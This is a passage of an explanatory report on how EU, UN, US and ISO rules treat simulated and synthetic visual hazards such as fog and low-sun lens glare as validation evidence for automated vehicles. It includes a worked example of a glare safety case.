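| Time to collision when the warning starts | ±0.2 s |
| Distance remaining after the car stops | ±1.0 m |
| Impact speed | ±1.0 m/s |

The figures are provisional, and at least 75 percent of the repeated tests in each group have to meet the criteria. The protocol lets carmakers assume "perfect perception", in which the simulated car recognises every object within its sensors' idealised field of view. It would therefore recognise a pedestrian there even if glare would hide that pedestrian from a real car. Euro NCAP's tolerances for braking and speed therefore don't help in judging a synthetic visual hazard.

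### Covered sensors in car parks

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU regulation by replacing one figure in Annex III and a paragraph on how manufacturers manage their suppliers. It did not change Part 4, which covers simulation.

Its main addition is a set of requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park at no more than 30 km/h. The requirements are a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type, starting with valet parking.

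Two of the new tests resemble entries in the CV-HAZOP list. In one, testers check that the car reacts safely when they cover the sensors that monitor its path. In the other, they put difficult objects in its path, such as objects with a very uniform surface, little contrast with the background or a reflective finish. The authority sets the criteria for passing. These physical tests are practical because a car park is small and the car is slow. Covering a lens is also much easier than testing with the sun 4 degrees above the horizon behind a pedestrian.

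### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum WP.29 adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which set common safety requirements and a shared validation method (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's type approvals, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members each decide how to bring it into national law.

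The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the text of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object. The global regulation has no common starting date because it depends on national legislation.

The maker has to submit a safety case supported by virtual, track and road tests. There is no single performance figure that every vehicle has to reach, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-fail tests. The statement appears in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

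The simulation requirements closely resemble the EU's. According to London, the draft required makers to describe their simulation tools, state the tools' limits and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The quality of the simulation must be proportionate to the risk. A late amendment to the global regulation, proposed on 10 June, adds a paragraph requiring makers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). For synthetic fog, the scope might be uniform daytime fog with a visibility of 100 to 600 metres, which would exclude a result for a street at night.

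The assessor also has to judge whether the virtual, track and road tests together cover enough of the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes this requirement in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* and concludes that distance driven no longer counts as evidence. That conclusion is too strong, because road tests are one of the three kinds of evidence the assessor has to combine. Coverage also doesn't measure image quality. A thousand images showing every density of fog would count as covering fog even if the detector responds to them differently than to real fog.

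Under draft guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may request tests with different parameters or environmental assumptions from the maker's, provided that the toolchain can handle them. An assessor who suspects that a maker tested only convenient sun angles could ask for others. A European Commission proposal, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) page, would let assessors run their confirmatory tests virtually, again within the toolchain's scope. But if the assessor uses the maker's simulation, any error in its flare model will affect both sets of results.

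The guidance is unfinished. In September 2026, the working party responsible for automated vehicles asked for a revised version to go to WP.29 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). Regulation 185 may therefore take effect about two months before the guidance explaining it is adopted. The guidance covers the credibility of simulation but will not create new obligations.

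#### Too much detail or too little

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supports the global regulation but calls its simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive" because they cover even the qualifications of individual employees. It also complains that the text contains no clear benchmark for sufficient validation, so a carmaker can't tell when it has tested enough. It doubts that any authority currently has the technical capacity to assess a safety case in the depth the rules call for, and warns that countries may judge the same simulation differently.

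The Alliance has an interest in lighter regulation, and its objection to recording who ran the simulation is weak, because someone who doesn't know that a fog program expects distances in metres can produce a useless test even with excellent software. The Alliance's point about the missing benchmark is much stronger. Without a benchmark, two authorities could both follow the rules and still reach opposite decisions from the same glare images and the same 5-point tolerance.

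At a workshop in May 2026 on extending virtual testing to other vehicle regulations, most participants wanted to start from the text for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills of auditors among the matters on which they still needed to agree. China has announced a national regulation based on the global text, with more detailed provisions of its own.

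The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology". A critic quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International says that weather and materials can be hard to simulate realistically and that sensor models need to improve. The evidence on rain and night scenes supports that criticism.

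### Self-certification in the United States

An American carmaker certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards and doesn't need an authority's approval before selling them. By law, those standards have to be objective and measurable. NHTSA can investigate later and require a recall.

The global regulation doesn't change this by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (January 2026) explains that each country in the 1998 treaty is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of a new global regulation. A country that can't do so has to explain why. NHTSA asked whether the draft conflicts with American standards.

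The Alliance argues that reviewing a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale amounts to type approval, which NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the staff to carry out. The Alliance would prefer rules on documents and audits, with the agency concentrating on vehicles already on the road.

Under self-certification, a regulator may therefore see a maker's evidence about fog or glare only after crashes, as when NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of these conditions were in its test data. An American maker can still run every check in the EU's Part 4, and may have to if it sells in Europe, but under self-certification nobody has to approve the tolerance it chooses in advance.

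Even in Europe, the strictest rules, those in Regulation 185, don't cover driver-assistance systems, in which the driver remains responsible. A separate United Nations regulation covers these systems and also has an annex on the credibility of virtual testing.

### Standards for simulators, sensors and data

The laws leave much open, so makers and authorities may turn to technical standards for a common method. In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, its first scheme for qualifying the virtual environments in which automated vehicles are tested. The scheme covers how well the environment performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it (Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*). It can support an application under Regulation 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's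 requirements.

According to ISO, the standard doesn't cover the assessment of individual models, such as those of sensors. This is an important gap for visual hazards, because even if a simulator has a sound development process and well-trained users, the standard doesn't assess whether its lens flare is accurate.

*Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook*, published in January 2026 by the British industry group TechWorks, describes what a maker should document to show that a sensor model is credible within the simulator that uses it. The simulator matters because a camera model that works well with one renderer may receive the wrong amount of light from another. TechWorks expects the other parts of the toolchain to need similar documents.

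rFpro's account of its own product shows why such a handbook needs careful reading. London says that the company has "fully validated" its lighting, fog and overcast clouds against theoretical data, and its camera model against both theory and experiments. Under the EU's definitions, comparing fog with theory is mostly verification. It can show that the program solves the scattering equations correctly, but validation would require a comparison with real fog.

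ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It uses the term "triggering condition" for something in a scenario that can lead the system to behave dangerously, such as a low sun that makes it miss a pedestrian. Developers have to identify these conditions, estimate the risk, test the known ones and search for unknown ones. A catalogue such as CV-HAZOP can supply candidates, but a picture of each one isn't enough, because the developer also has to work out what the vehicle would do after the camera misses the pedestrian.

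ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It defines a separate life cycle for datasets, in which developers specify what the data must contain, check the data against that specification and keep them up to date. For synthetic test images, the specification would include the severity levels and the labelling rules. Developers would also need to show that their test images are sufficiently independent of their training images, which is doubtful if the same program generated the fog in both.

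The Alliance wants regulators to accept compliance with established ISO standards wherever those standards overlap with the global regulation. Makers would then not have to document the same work twice, but this would not settle how accurate artificial glare has to be.

### Synthetic glare as evidence

Suppose a maker wants to show that its camera system detects a standing adult in time when the sun is low. It photographs pedestrians on several streets, measures the stray light in its camera and adds the matching flare to the photographs. Under the EU's Part 4, its handbook would have to include roughly the following:

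| Subject | What the maker would have to show |
|---|---|
| Objective and scope | The exact claim, such as detection at 30 metres with the sun 1 to 13 degrees above the horizon, in daylight and dry weather |
| Assumptions and limits | The condition of the lens and windscreen, and effects missing from the images, such as flicker |
| Sensor model | Stray-light measurements of the production camera behind the actual windscreen, for every relevant sun angle |
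| Environment model | Realistic brightness for the sun, the road and the shaded side of the pedestrian |
| Verification | Correct calculation of the flare in linear light, before the pixels clip |
| Validation | The detector's results on real and artificial glare in matching scenes |
| Tolerance | The largest acceptable difference, with reasons |
| Uncertainty | The effect of measurement errors and of differences between individual cameras |
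| Traceability | The software version, settings and source photograph for every image |
| People | The training of those who made, validated and used the images |

Validation is likely to be the hardest part. Without a published comparison of matching real and simulated glare, the maker would have to produce its own, for example by shading the lens with a card. It would also need to choose the sun angles carefully, because Part 4 requires enough validation scenarios for the simulation to perform the same way outside them. A match at 10 degrees is weak evidence for 1 degree, where the sun may be inside the frame.

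The uncertainty can be large even when the flare model is good. The brightness of a ghost varies with the square of the lens surface's reflectance. If a surface reflects 0.5 percent of the light on average but between 0.4 and 0.6 percent in individual cameras, a ghost that adds 400 cd/m² in the average camera adds between 256 and 576 cd/m² in the others. The maker should also run the detector on the brightest version.

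The safety margin affects how fast the vehicle may drive. Suppose the detector finds pedestrians at up to 45 metres with average flare and up to 38 metres with the brightest, and that in the matching scenes real glare shortened the distance by up to 4 metres more than artificial glare did. The maker can then claim only 34 metres, which is 38 minus 4. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier examples, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 37 metres from 60 km/h. The evidence would therefore support driving into a low sun at 50 km/h but not at 60, although the 45-metre figure for average flare seemed to allow both.

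Good images would still not be enough for approval, because they test detection in single frames and don't show whether the vehicle detects that its view has deteriorated and slows down. The maker would need to test that in a closed loop, and preferably also on a track with a dummy pedestrian and a real low sun.

### Is an edited photograph a simulation?

The EU's Part 4 was clearly written with driving simulators in mind, and it doesn't mention edited photographs. It defines simulation as the imitation of a real process or system "over time". On a strict reading, this excludes a single photograph with added glare, because nothing in it changes.

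A recorded drive with glare added to every frame fits much better. Part 4 includes open-loop testing, in which the system reacts to a recorded traffic situation but can't influence it. It also uses the term "sensor stimulation" for feeding artificial signals to the part being tested. The formula that calculates the flare is a model in the regulation's broad sense of a representation of a phenomenon. ISO/PAS 34506 also covers open-loop environments.

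Classifying the pictures as ordinary test data would spare the maker some of the paperwork in Part 4, but the authority would still need a reason to believe that the detector responds to them as it does to real glare. The authority can reasonably ask for the same comparison with real images however the pictures are classified.

Video made by a diffusion model could also count as the output of a simulation, but the maker would struggle to document it. A flare program has physical parameters, such as the reflectance of a lens surface, and the maker can measure them and estimate their uncertainty. The maker can't do this for a prompt such as "strong low sun", which has no unit. It could still compare the results with real glare, but it couldn't identify which assumption caused a mismatch. It would also have to check that the model hadn't removed or moved any pedestrians.

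Developers of such models seem to expect further rules. Wayve, which uses a generative world model to vary its recordings, contributed to ISO/PAS 34506. Its policy lead, Daniel Quirke, welcomed the standard and said he looked forward to it covering "the latest advances in simulation methods".

One existing requirement applies well to diffusion models. If a simulation involves chance, Part 4 requires the maker to measure how much its results vary and to be able to repeat a run exactly. With a diffusion model, the maker would generate several versions of each scene from different random starting values, report how the detection rate varies, and store the starting values with the images. The maker would also need to keep a copy of the model. A maker that edits images through an online service may be unable to repeat the test once the provider replaces the model.
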